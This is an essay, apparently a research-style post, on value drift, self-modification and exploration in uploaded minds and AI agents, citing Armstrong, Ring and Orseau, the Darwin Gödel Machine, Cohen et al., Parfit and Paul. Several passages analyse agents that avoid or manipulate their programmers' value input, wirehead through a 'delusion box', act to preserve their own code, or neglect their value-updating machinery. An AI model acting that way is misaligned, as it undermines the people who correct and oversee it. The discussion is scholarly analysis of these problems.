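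Benson-Tilsen expected such upheavals "pretty soon, with high likelihood". The person he was talking to had trouble believing that a mind, perhaps especially an extremely capable one, would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself so thoroughly that few of even its largest features lasted long. Benson-Tilsen then narrowed his claim to the overthrow of what people currently regard as core architecture. He had no idea what would happen in the long run, but he guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses.

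A mind might therefore replace nearly all of its workings and still keep its core values. The argument from values implies that it has a reason to carry them over with each change. But it would have to find them first, which may be hard if they are spread through the old workings. In another essay, *Does novel understanding imply novel agency / values?*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind's values must change when it comes to understand more.

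Benson-Tilsen doubts that a cautious mind could avoid the problem by learning no more than it needs. In *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (2023), he argues that using a mind and changing it are hard to separate. For example, a chess player who wants to develop pieces quickly in an unusual position has to work out what that general idea means there, which is already much of the work of having a new idea. The mind could do this work and then forget it, but he thinks that arrangement would be delicate and probably unnatural. A commenter objected that today's neural networks seem to do this when they reason at length and then discard the reasoning. Benson-Tilsen replied that people do something crucial to their intelligence that language models don't do, even on tasks the models perform well.

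Another reader found the steps from knowledge to deep change, and from deep change to strong pursuit of goals, too unclear to analyse. This criticism seems fair, because the argument gives no measure of how deep a change is and no rate at which such changes occur. It supports the view that stable values need an explanation better than it supports any prediction that they will change. Ordinary learning may be a more modest danger. A third reader suggested that an AI that kept learning could conclude that most of what people mean by "human" also applies to some artificial minds. An AI that wanted to protect humans would then protect a much larger group, without any change in how it reasons.

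### Values that are still being learned

A person who isn't sure whether eating meat is wrong might avoid a documentary about slaughterhouses because they expect it to convince them. They are keeping the question open because one of the answers would be inconvenient, not because they are protecting a settled value.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that an artificial agent could have the same motive. In his deliberately silly example, an agent thinks that baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts.

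Suppose the agent judges the future by its present, divided values, so a cake and a death are each worth half a point. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, worth 0.5, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. So it doesn't ask. Judging by present values keeps the realistic agent faithful to its goals, but it hinders an agent that is supposed to be learning its values.

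Armstrong then lets the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold at the time. This removes the problem if the agent has no idea what the answer will be. But suppose it has worked out that its programmers will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth a full point, and not asking still leads to three deaths at half a point each. The agent again prefers 1.5 points to 1, so it does not ask. If cakes were the easy option, it would give up something to hear the same answer. A clever agent could also choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or ask a leading question.

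An agent that estimates probabilities properly can't expect new evidence to move its estimates in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have moved them. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that asks which of two sets of values it should have may go from even odds to certainty, but it mustn't be able to predict which set the answer will favor.

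Even this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects 1.5 points from making three of the easier one. If it then learned that the harder one is right, it would expect only 1 point, so it would rather not know, even though learning this wouldn't make either cakes or deaths more likely to be right overall. Armstrong therefore requires that the agent be unable to shift its expected values given any fact. He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

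His alternative is an "indifferent" agent, which has no motive to steer what it will come to value. It follows one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to follow another, v. At that moment, it adds a constant to its score:

new score = v − (what it expects from v after the change) + (what it would have expected from u without the change)

If the agent expects 80 from its old values and only 30 from the new ones, its expected score after the change is 30 − 30 + 80 = 80. If the new values are easy to satisfy and it expects 95 from them, the score is still 95 − 95 + 80 = 80. The agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal, speeding it up or influencing which new values it brings. Armstrong proves that such an agent wholeheartedly pursues its old values before the change and its new values after it. He assumes the signal has a tiny chance of failing, so the agent can always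 work out what it would have expected without the change.

Because of this indifference, an agent that now wants cakes and will soon want forests would burn down a forest to bake one more cake, since forests don't matter to it until it values them. Armstrong also mentions that the agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build helpers that lack it. Indifference doesn't make the new values good either, and he regards getting an agent to converge on values that suit humans as a much bigger part of the problem.

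### How far starting values limit a mind

The LessWrong commenter who expected stability thought that a mind's starting values would narrowly limit where it could end up. Errors of judgement weaken that limit without pushing the mind in any particular direction. A founder who makes three careful changes in a century will probably stay within the limit, but if the founder makes thousands of casual ones, we can't infer much about the result from what the founder wanted.

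When a mind's concepts change, its old values still influence its new ones, because the mind is trying to translate them. But the result also depends on what the mind discovers and how it translates, neither of which is part of its starting values. The old values probably constrain the result most when a goal has an obvious counterpart in almost any picture of the world, as the end of the corridor did. If Benson-Tilsen is right, even those goals will last only in a mind that has some way of keeping them.

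For a mind that is still learning what it values, the limit could be tighter or looser than the commenter supposed. A mind that steers its own learning may turn a slight early preference, or a convenience, into a permanent value by avoiding whatever would have changed its mind. An indifferent agent would adopt whatever values its signals taught it, so its starting values would barely limit it, and whoever controlled the signals would set the limit. An uploaded person would probably be somewhere in between, with firm views on some questions and open views on others, where those they spent time with would have a lot of influence.

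## Reasons to seek out distant states of mind

Values can shift unintentionally, but the LessWrong commenter who would happily take up theism for a while had a deliberate change in mind, motivated by curiosity. Curiosity can include several different motives. A mind may want to know something that it can only learn in another state, or it may want the experience itself. It may be bored or stuck in its current state. If it has many copies, it may want to explore a state because none of the others has tried it. Each motive depends on something the mind already values, so a mind that acts on one of them follows its present values as faithfully as the mind that guards its forest.

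### Knowledge from the inside

A child can know that adults fall in love and still not understand why they make such a fuss about it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suggests that adults may be in the same position with emotions that human brains never evolved the capacity to feel.

People outside a state can also misjudge what it is worth. Bostrom reports that many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than live as paraplegics, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He thinks people with first-hand experience are usually better judges. But entering a state can also change the person judging it, so an atheist won't give much weight to a convert's recommendation to convert.

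Bostrom mentions a theory on which something is valuable for a person exactly when they would value it if they were perfectly rational, perfectly informed and perfectly acquainted with it. He doesn't rest his case on this theory, but a mind that accepted it would have a standing reason to become acquainted with unfamiliar states. In the earlier example of a species without a sense of humour, members who held this view would want to try humour before turning it down.

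Bostrom also argues from the number of ways of living that nobody has tried. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley, until a sage comes down from the ridge and describes plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. The tribe could reasonably suppose that so much land contains something of great value. Similarly, people with greater capacities could live in far more ways than people can now, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that the ways open to us already include all the best ones.

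I find the analogy less helpful for deciding whether to explore, because the sage could look at the plains from the ridge and then go home, while a mind may have to enter a state to learn what it is like. The size of the space also doesn't show how much of it is worth visiting, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

A new state can also make a mind feel that it has learned something when it hasn't. In the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), the consciousness researcher Gómez Emilsson discusses people who feel that they have merged with the cosmos and conclude that everyone is one consciousness. Their sense of self may only have changed. An atheist who spent a month as a believer would learn what certainty about God feels like, but that certainty would be poor evidence that God exists.

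The core value behind this kind of exploration is understanding, or something that understanding helps achieve. A counsellor might want to experience grief in order to comfort the bereaved, but would refuse a form of grief that left them indifferent to other people, because they would then no longer care about comforting anyone.

### An agent that wants only to know

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) compares agents that can modify their own code but have different goals. One of its problems is the "Simpleton Gambit", which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of a larger reward than the agent could get in any other way, provided that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximizes its utility accepts, although it will do very badly if it has misunderstood the offer.

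In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Feeds itself those observations |
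| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids using it constantly |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of r, out of a maximum of 1, if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will start using the box once it thinks the probability that such a box exists is above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

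The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because of its utility function:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the agent's history so far, and ρ(h) is the total probability the agent originally gave to the possible worlds that fit this history. Suppose it begins with eight equally likely worlds. Before it rules any out, ρ is 1 and its utility is −1. An experiment that eliminates four raises its utility to −0.5, and when only one world is left its utility is −0.125. If the agent uses the box to feed itself an invented sequence, it can't distinguish between the worlds that contain such a box, because they would all show it the same thing. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau gave the intuition that manipulation can fake rewards but not knowledge.

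Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. Under certain conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like a "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its original code. That aim can end exploration. For example, if the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it, the survival agent will eventually stop taking that action for good. It wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless or even very useful. The knowledge-seeking agent also becomes more timid when it can die, but Ring and Orseau expect it to keep seeking knowledge.

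Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with arguments, giving proofs where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function and way of weighting the future. Ring and Orseau's argument that a knowledge-seeking agent will avoid relying on the delusion box covers only an agent that already knows which world it is in. They expect that an agent still learning which world it is in will behave similarly, but they don't argue for this separately.

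*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that aims to explore its world completely and optimally. One fixed value can therefore lead to a lot of exploration. The agent has a reason to refuse any edit that would make it incurious, since an incurious successor would rule out fewer possibilities about what its world is like. But it has no special interest in minds. In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code is part of its world, so it might learn something by altering itself, but it might learn much more from a telescope. An uploaded person would explore mind-space out of curiosity only if they particularly wanted to understand minds.

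### Experience for its own sake

To tell whether someone wants knowledge or experience, we can ask whether they would still enter a distant state of mind if they knew they would forget it afterwards. A person who wanted to know what faith is like would see little point in a month of belief they would forget, but someone who wanted the experience itself might still choose it, as people go to parties they will barely remember.

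Bostrom imagines a person who has just turned 170 and plays a game that mixes art, dance and humour with abilities that nobody has today. The game is more fun than anything they did in their first hundred years. They talk with friends in a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts no present-day human could think. This person would want to play the game again even if they learned very little from another round.

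Valuing experience isn't enough to make a mind explore. A mind that cared only about pleasure would look for the most pleasant state it could find and stay there. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does this by giving every outcome the top score, and the reinforcement-learning agent does it by using the delusion box. To keep exploring, a mind has to value variety, so that its hundredth evening of bliss adds less than its first evening of something strange. Such a mind would refuse a pill that made it content with one pleasure forever, even though it would be very happy after taking it.

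Someone with this value might still worry that distant states would spoil the pleasures they already have. Bostrom thinks they needn't worry, since a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song.

Other values may keep someone from seeking a distant state of mind. Bostrom's example is Mr Bloggs, who is so committed to his wife that he would never go against her most central wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. The change might make him healthier and wiser and still be bad for him all things considered. Bostrom thinks most people have no commitment that would rule out becoming posthuman altogether. Many would still rule out particular states, such as a year in which they didn't care about their children.

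### Boredom and character

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would become unbearable. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and eventually refuses the elixir and dies.

Williams argues that this isn't bad luck, because everything that could happen to a woman of her character and mean something to her has already happened. If her character changed, new things might matter to her, but she would have to ask why she should look forward to that life now. Williams wants an endless life to be recognisably his own and to fit the aims he already has, and he doubts that any could do both without becoming tedious.

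In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an uploaded man called Peer has set up software, which he calls his exoself, to give him a new ruling passion at random intervals. He writes comic operas, later becomes absorbed in higher mathematics, and then makes table legs on a lathe until they fill a warehouse. He wants each of these things for its own sake while the passion lasts, so some of his core values change.

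Peer loves making table legs, but he leaves his exoself running even though the software will one day make him stop. The argument from values implies that he should switch it off. He seems to want to make table legs only for as long as he goes on wanting to, like the person who wants to visit Japan next year if they still feel like it. He explores because his wish for a life of changing passions survives each change. If the exoself ever gave him a passion he couldn't bear to lose, he would have a reason to disable the software, and might then keep that passion forever.

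Williams could object that the composer of comic operas has nothing to gain from a future in a carpentry workshop. Bostrom partly agrees, and says in a footnote that a very long life will become static or repetitive unless the mind keeps growing. But he thinks a person could grow a great deal and remain themselves, especially if the changes were gradual, they freely chose each one, and they kept their old abilities, memories and many of their basic desires. He argues that we shouldn't hold self-modification to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or religious conversion. A person's character could then keep growing in ways they would now welcome. Peer's random passions don't fit this account very well, since he doesn't choose each one.

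A mind that can edit itself can also remove its ability to feel bored, which is much easier than exploring. A mind that disliked only the feeling of boredom would do that and stay where it was. Boredom leads to exploration only in a mind that would object to repeating itself even if the repetition felt fine.

### When the direct route is a dead end

A mind can get stuck even if it isn't bored. A climber in fog who wants to reach the highest point in the country but only ever walks uphill will probably stop on some small hill, where every step leads down. Computer scientists call such a place a local optimum, which is better than everything near it but worse than something further away. The LessWrong reader who thought a thousand brilliant people might all run into dead ends had the same problem in mind.

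Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's "novelty search" deals with it by ignoring the goal. Suppose a program is trying to evolve a controller that steers a robot out of a maze, and that a dead-end corridor runs very close to the exit. If the program keeps the controllers that finish nearest the exit, it will fill up with robots at the end of that corridor. Novelty search works differently:

1. It runs each controller and records where the robot ends up.
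2. It gives the controller a novelty score, the average distance from that end point to the k nearest end points of other controllers, including earlier ones in an archive.
3. It makes slightly altered copies of the controllers with the highest scores, and adds unusual ones to the archive.
4. It repeats this until one of the robots happens to reach the exit.

If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 4 centimetres from its nearest neighbours scores 2. A robot that stops in an empty corner, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres from its nearest neighbours, scores 30, even if it is further from the exit than any other robot. Its descendants can start from there and find a way round.

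MAP-Elites, an algorithm by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, combines novelty with performance. Its user chooses features in which solutions can differ, such as the height and weight of a walking robot, and divides them into a grid. The algorithm picks a robot from the grid at random, alters it slightly, tests how fast the new one walks and finds the square that matches its height and weight. The new robot takes that square if the square is empty or holds a slower robot. A slow, heavy robot can therefore survive as the best of its kind, and one of its descendants may be the fastest light robot.

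Both methods require someone to choose what counts as different. A search that measured novelty by the colour of the robot's paint would produce many colours without finding the exit. A self-modifying mind would have to make the same choice, and the two LessWrong commenters had not agreed on how to make it.

This reason to explore depends very little on a mind's values. Even an agent that wants only paperclips would want to escape a poor way of making them. It might try strange habits of thought or rebuild its memory, and accept worse results for a while, if it expected to make more paperclips in the end. But it would explore only different ways of working and thinking, not different goals. The agent would also have to suspect that it was stuck, which it couldn't tell by looking at nearby states, since they would all be worse.

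### Copies that divide the work

Copies of a mind can try many ways of living at once, but they cover fewer when some choose the same one. Suppose a hundred copies each pick one of a hundred unfamiliar ways of living at random. On average, about 63 will be tried and 37 will not. If the copies keep a shared list of which ones are taken, they can try all hundred.

A copy will care about this only if it values what the group achieves. A copy that wants to hear a new kind of music gains nothing when another copy hears it, but one that wants somebody to write that music, or to find a proof, has a good reason to explore states of mind that nobody else has explored.

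The gain is also smaller for knowledge that a mind can get only through experience. A copy that returned from a year of faith could share the hymns it had written, but it couldn't tell the others what believing had been like, just as adults can't explain romantic love to a child. The others would have to experience it themselves, unless they could somehow take on the copy's memories.

Having many copies can also make a risky state more acceptable, as it did for the LessWrong commenter who considered becoming permanently rigid. If the other copies still have the founder's values, losing one copy does those values very little harm. A copy that cares more about the values than about itself can therefore explore more freely.

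### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a related kind of search to AI agents that write software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

The search began with one agent, made of a language model and some Python code that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite this code, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, but it could not change the language model or the rules of the search.

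In each of 80 rounds, the search program picks an agent from an archive to be a parent. A separate language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the parent writes it into a new version of its own code. The program then tests this child on programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. The chance that the program picks a particular agent as a parent is proportional to

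w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only a fifth and has no children gets 0.047, almost the same chance.

The agents improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full version of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also used a smaller set of Polyglot tasks to test versions of the method with parts removed.

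| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the agents hardly improved. But more than half of the difference on SWE-bench disappears when the program can return to the best agent so far, a cautious strategy that any careful mind might adopt. The rise from 39.7% to 50.0% is better evidence for also exploring from weaker agents. Twice in the best agent's lineage, an agent scored below its parent before the lineage recovered and overtook every earlier agent. On Polyglot, three runs of the full method averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the eight-point gap there looks larger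 than ordinary variation between runs.

Only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The program discarded the others and continued from the archive, but a lone mind that damaged itself like this might be unable to recover.

This is a search through agent code for a higher score on a fixed test. It does not show an agent choosing new values. People chose the score, a fixed formula determined which agents became parents, and weak agents survived because their descendants might score well.

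Later systems let agents change more of the process by which they improve. In the 2025 system, a fixed procedure wrote the instructions for each improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. The new agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. Their median score at predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.710, though part of this gain came from learning to format answers correctly. Without an archive, the median stayed at 0.

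In another task, the agents had to design a reward that would train a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a local optimum, because the robot can get higher by jumping. Hyperagents nearly always found a reward that made it jump, while agents from the older system often got no further than standing, even after people had adapted that system to the task. Hyperagents' median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but without an archive it reached only 0.116.

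Other successors change how the search is guided. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a group. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which replays its past discoveries to improve how it explores but leaves the coding agent unchanged.

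In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for picking parents. If an agent had rewritten itself to care about poetry and neglected the tests, it would have scored badly, and the program would seldom have picked it as a parent.

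## Whether a mind that changes itself can come back

When one of Zhang and colleagues' coding agents lost the ability to edit code, the search program dropped it and continued from an earlier agent in its archive. The agents couldn't change that rule. A person who rewrites their own mind would need to set up a similar arrangement in advance, because afterwards they might not want to go back.

The LessWrong commenter who expected stability turned this into a dilemma. Suppose an explorer who is more flexible than 90% of people could become someone who never wants to change. The commenter argued that refusing would rule out about 90% of mind-space on that one issue, while accepting would probably be permanent.

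The 90% looks too high. It is a share of people, not of mind-space, and most people who are less flexible than the explorer still change their minds about some things. The explorer could also take on nearly everything else about a rigid person, such as their faith or daily routine, and stay willing to leave. The explorer would miss only the experience of not wanting to leave. That may still matter, because someone who takes up a religion planning to drop it at the end of the month isn't in the position of a devout believer.

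The explorer's answer was to set an alarm that would end the change.

### Who could force a return

An alarm inside the altered mind, set to prompt its return, probably wouldn't work if that mind objected to all change. It would judge the return by the values it had at the time and reject it, and if it could edit itself, it would remove the alarm. Other states are less of a problem. Someone who had made themselves melancholy for a year might be very glad to change back when the alarm went off.

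So something other than the altered mind has to hold the backup and be able to start it without that mind's consent. A simple program would follow its instructions whatever the altered mind said, but it couldn't reconsider them if something unexpected happened. Another copy of the founder could reconsider, and it would start with the founder's own reasons for wanting the return, although its values might change while it waited. The altered mind must also be unable to reach the backup, which is easier to arrange for a month in a closed simulation than for ten years in the outside world.

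Even if the keeper can force a return, doing so might be wrong when the altered mind begs to stay as it is. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, retells a very similar story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Pyotr, a young Russian count and a socialist, signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. Only his wife Anna can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it.

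Parfit thinks Anna should keep her promise, although the person who received a promise can normally release the other from it. He argues that the older Pyotr can't release her because Pyotr is now, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young socialist.

A keeper could give the same reason for ignoring the altered mind. But if the altered mind is a different person, switching it off ends the life of someone who wants to go on living, whereas Anna only denies her husband some land. So Parfit's reasoning supports keeping the promise but also makes it much worse to have asked for it. The keeper could avoid this by starting the backup and leaving the altered mind running. That would bring back the founder, but the altered mind would remain as a rigid person who never leaves.

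### What a restored mind keeps

A mind restored from a backup remembers nothing of its time in the modified state. A mind that wanted to know what that state was like would have to bring back its memories too.

Those memories could preserve some of the change. A person who clearly remembers being certain of God, and why leaving felt like a betrayal, may not be quite the same atheist as before. The more thoroughly the restoration removes the change, the less the founder learns. Somebody who makes many trips and keeps all the memories might drift far from their starting point, even if every return succeeds.

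It is also unclear whether the restored mind would be the founder. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) describes two views that Parfit distinguished. On the intuitive view, there is always a definite answer to whether a future person is you, and it depends on more than the facts about your body and psychology. On the view Parfit preferred, a future person is you if unbranched chains of similarity and causation connect their mental states to yours.

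The condition about branching has odd results. If a technician uploads you to a computer, the upload is you, unless the technician also uploads you to a second one, in which case neither is. The founder would likewise survive if the keeper stopped the altered mind before starting the backup, but perhaps not if both ran at once. Parfit thought it absurd to care about such a difference and concluded that identity isn't what matters. On his view it still makes sense to want some future person to have your memories and carry out your plans, though less strongly than people ordinarily want to survive. A founder who agreed with him could ask how much of them the restored mind would keep, instead of whether it would be them.

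### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10 to the founder and never returning costs 1,000, both by the founder's present values. If p is the chance of never returning, the trip is worth taking when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 1,000

which means that p must be below 10/1,010, or about 1%. The numbers are invented, but most founders would probably rate the loss of themselves far above the benefit of one trip.

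If the founder has become 100 copies that share the same stake equally, losing one copy means losing 10. A trip that brings the group 10 is then worth taking if the chance of losing the copy is below 50%. This explains why the LessWrong explorer might become permanently rigid as one of a million, but not as the only one of their kind.

The higher threshold depends on the copy caring about the group. If it values its own return as much as the single founder did, it still stands to lose 1,000, and its threshold is still about 1%. The copies also have to run separate risks. If all 100 make the same trip and learn the same thing, the group gains only 10 and could lose all 1,000 to a flaw in the procedure.

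A lost copy might also turn against the others. Suppose there is some chance that it ruins all 99, which would add 990 to the loss.

| Chance that a lost copy ruins the others | Expected cost of losing it | The trip pays if the chance of loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 19.9 | 33% |
| 10% | 109 | 8.4% |
| 50% | 505 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of betrayal removes most of the advantage of having copies. A copy that only refuses to change may be harmless, but one that comes to believe nobody should change is far more dangerous, and it would know the founder's habits and weaknesses first-hand.

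Over a long life, a founder might also come to see never returning as a smaller loss. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider says she would gladly accept many enhancements if she knew she would still be herself, and that to be safe she would keep to slow, biological ones. But she adds that after hundreds of years she might long for a change and go ahead even if it could end her existence. If a founder came to count never returning as a loss of only 40, a trip worth 10 would be worth taking at any risk below 20%.

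### How rigid states accumulate

A risk that is acceptable once can be disastrous if a mind takes it repeatedly. A permanently rigid state is an absorbing state, meaning that a mind never leaves it. Suppose each mind in a large population has a 1% chance per period of becoming rigid. If nobody reverses these changes, and nobody adds or removes minds, the share still flexible after n periods is 0.99ⁿ. If keepers immediately reverse 99% of the changes, the chance of becoming permanently rigid falls to 0.01% per period, and the share still flexible is 0.9999ⁿ.

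| Periods | Still flexible, no reversals | Still flexible, 99% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 37% |

Without reversals, half the population is rigid after 69 periods. The rigid share grows because minds become rigid and don't change back. Most of these rigid minds may never have wanted to become so, and the remaining flexible ones may be as adventurous as ever.

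Good backups slow this down by a factor of about 100 but don't stop it. Some minds will stay flexible indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and each period's risk is 1% smaller than the last, about 37% of the population never becomes rigid. Minds could lower their risk by getting better at recognising dangerous states, or by exploring less as they get older.

### Agents that try everything

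Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about agents that learn from rewards. Researchers often assume that such an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

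An agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment of this kind, the gap between the discounted reward its policy can expect and the most that any policy could expect from the same situation shrinks to zero over time with probability 1. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard if it does as well as anything could from inside the trap.

The theorem is that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either see it happen or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it never again gets a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as a disaster too, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal freedom of action before none of its actions could destroy it.

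The proof starts with an agent that has tried something many times without success. There is a possible world that matches the real one so far, but in which one more attempt brings the highest reward forever. The agent must also do well in that world, and it can't tell the two apart unless it tries again. The same is true after each further attempt, so in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often. If one of these courses has at least an ε chance of being fatal each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, at most 37% of agents survive 1,000 attempts and at most 0.7% survive 5,000.

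The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". It is needed because an agent that found such a course could stop exploring. They add that even without this assumption, their conclusions hold for every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average.

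These agents follow one fixed policy and don't edit themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a self-modifying mind. But the event can be almost anything, including the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent could count as destroyed when its actions no longer affect what it observes or how much reward it gets. A founder permanently replaced by a rigid mind would be in much the same position.

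The agents in the theorem are doomed because they never rule anything out, but a curious person doesn't have to be like that. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question.

An agent that only maximises the reward it expects, given its beliefs, may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date is still to come is only about 1%. Trying again would lower the expected value to less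 than 0.46, so the agent keeps to the safe action. A founder who reasoned like this would explore a lot when young and then stop, which is one way to keep the risk falling.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing one. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must not cause a catastrophe. A self-modifying mind could similarly enter only states from which others have returned, but other minds would have to enter those states first.

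### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The calculation with 10 and 1,000 assumed that the founder could put a value on the trip. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is impossible for some choices.

She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it's wonderful but that you can't know what it's like until you are one. People normally make big decisions by imagining each possible future and choosing the one they prefer. You can't do that here, because you can't imagine being a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter either, because it reflects the preferences they have as vampires.

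Paul thinks many real choices have the same structure, including whether to have a first child and, for someone born deaf, whether to get a cochlear implant. Each experience could teach a person something they can learn only by going through it, and could also change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls the first effect epistemic transformation and the second personal transformation. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit can also be epistemically transformative, but little depends on it, so you can just try it.

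Paul's solution is to base the choice on whether you want to discover who you will become. In a review of *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) notes that this discovery must have value for you whether the experience turns out good or bad.

If she is right, the founder can't estimate the benefit of 10, or at least the part of it that depends on what rigidity feels like. The loss of 1,000 is easier to estimate. A founder who loves a daughter or a forest can ask how a permanently rigid successor would treat them, and answering doesn't require knowing what rigidity feels like. A founder who can estimate the loss but not the benefit has a good reason to refuse a permanent change.

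Temporary changes also make Paul's problem less severe, because a copy that returns with its memories can judge the trip by the founder's preferences, or something close to them. The vampires in her example can't give a human opinion of the change, because they never become human again. The other copies should still allow for bias in these reports, since they hear only from copies that came back.

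Paul's solution also favours the alarm. Someone who becomes permanently rigid discovers only once who they will become. If the founder values discovery for its own sake, a return is very valuable because it makes the next discovery possible.

### Giving future values a vote

Pettigrew became interested in such choices while he was trying to decide whether to adopt a child, a decision he had struggled with for over a decade. He knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued, and wasn't sure which values to decide by. He proposes that a person should decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a chief executive decides for a company:

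value of an option = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ

Here s is a possible outcome, and P(s) is how likely the person now thinks it is if they choose the option. Uₛ,ᵢ is how good the outcome is by the values they would have at time i, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight those values get. The weights for each outcome add up to 1.

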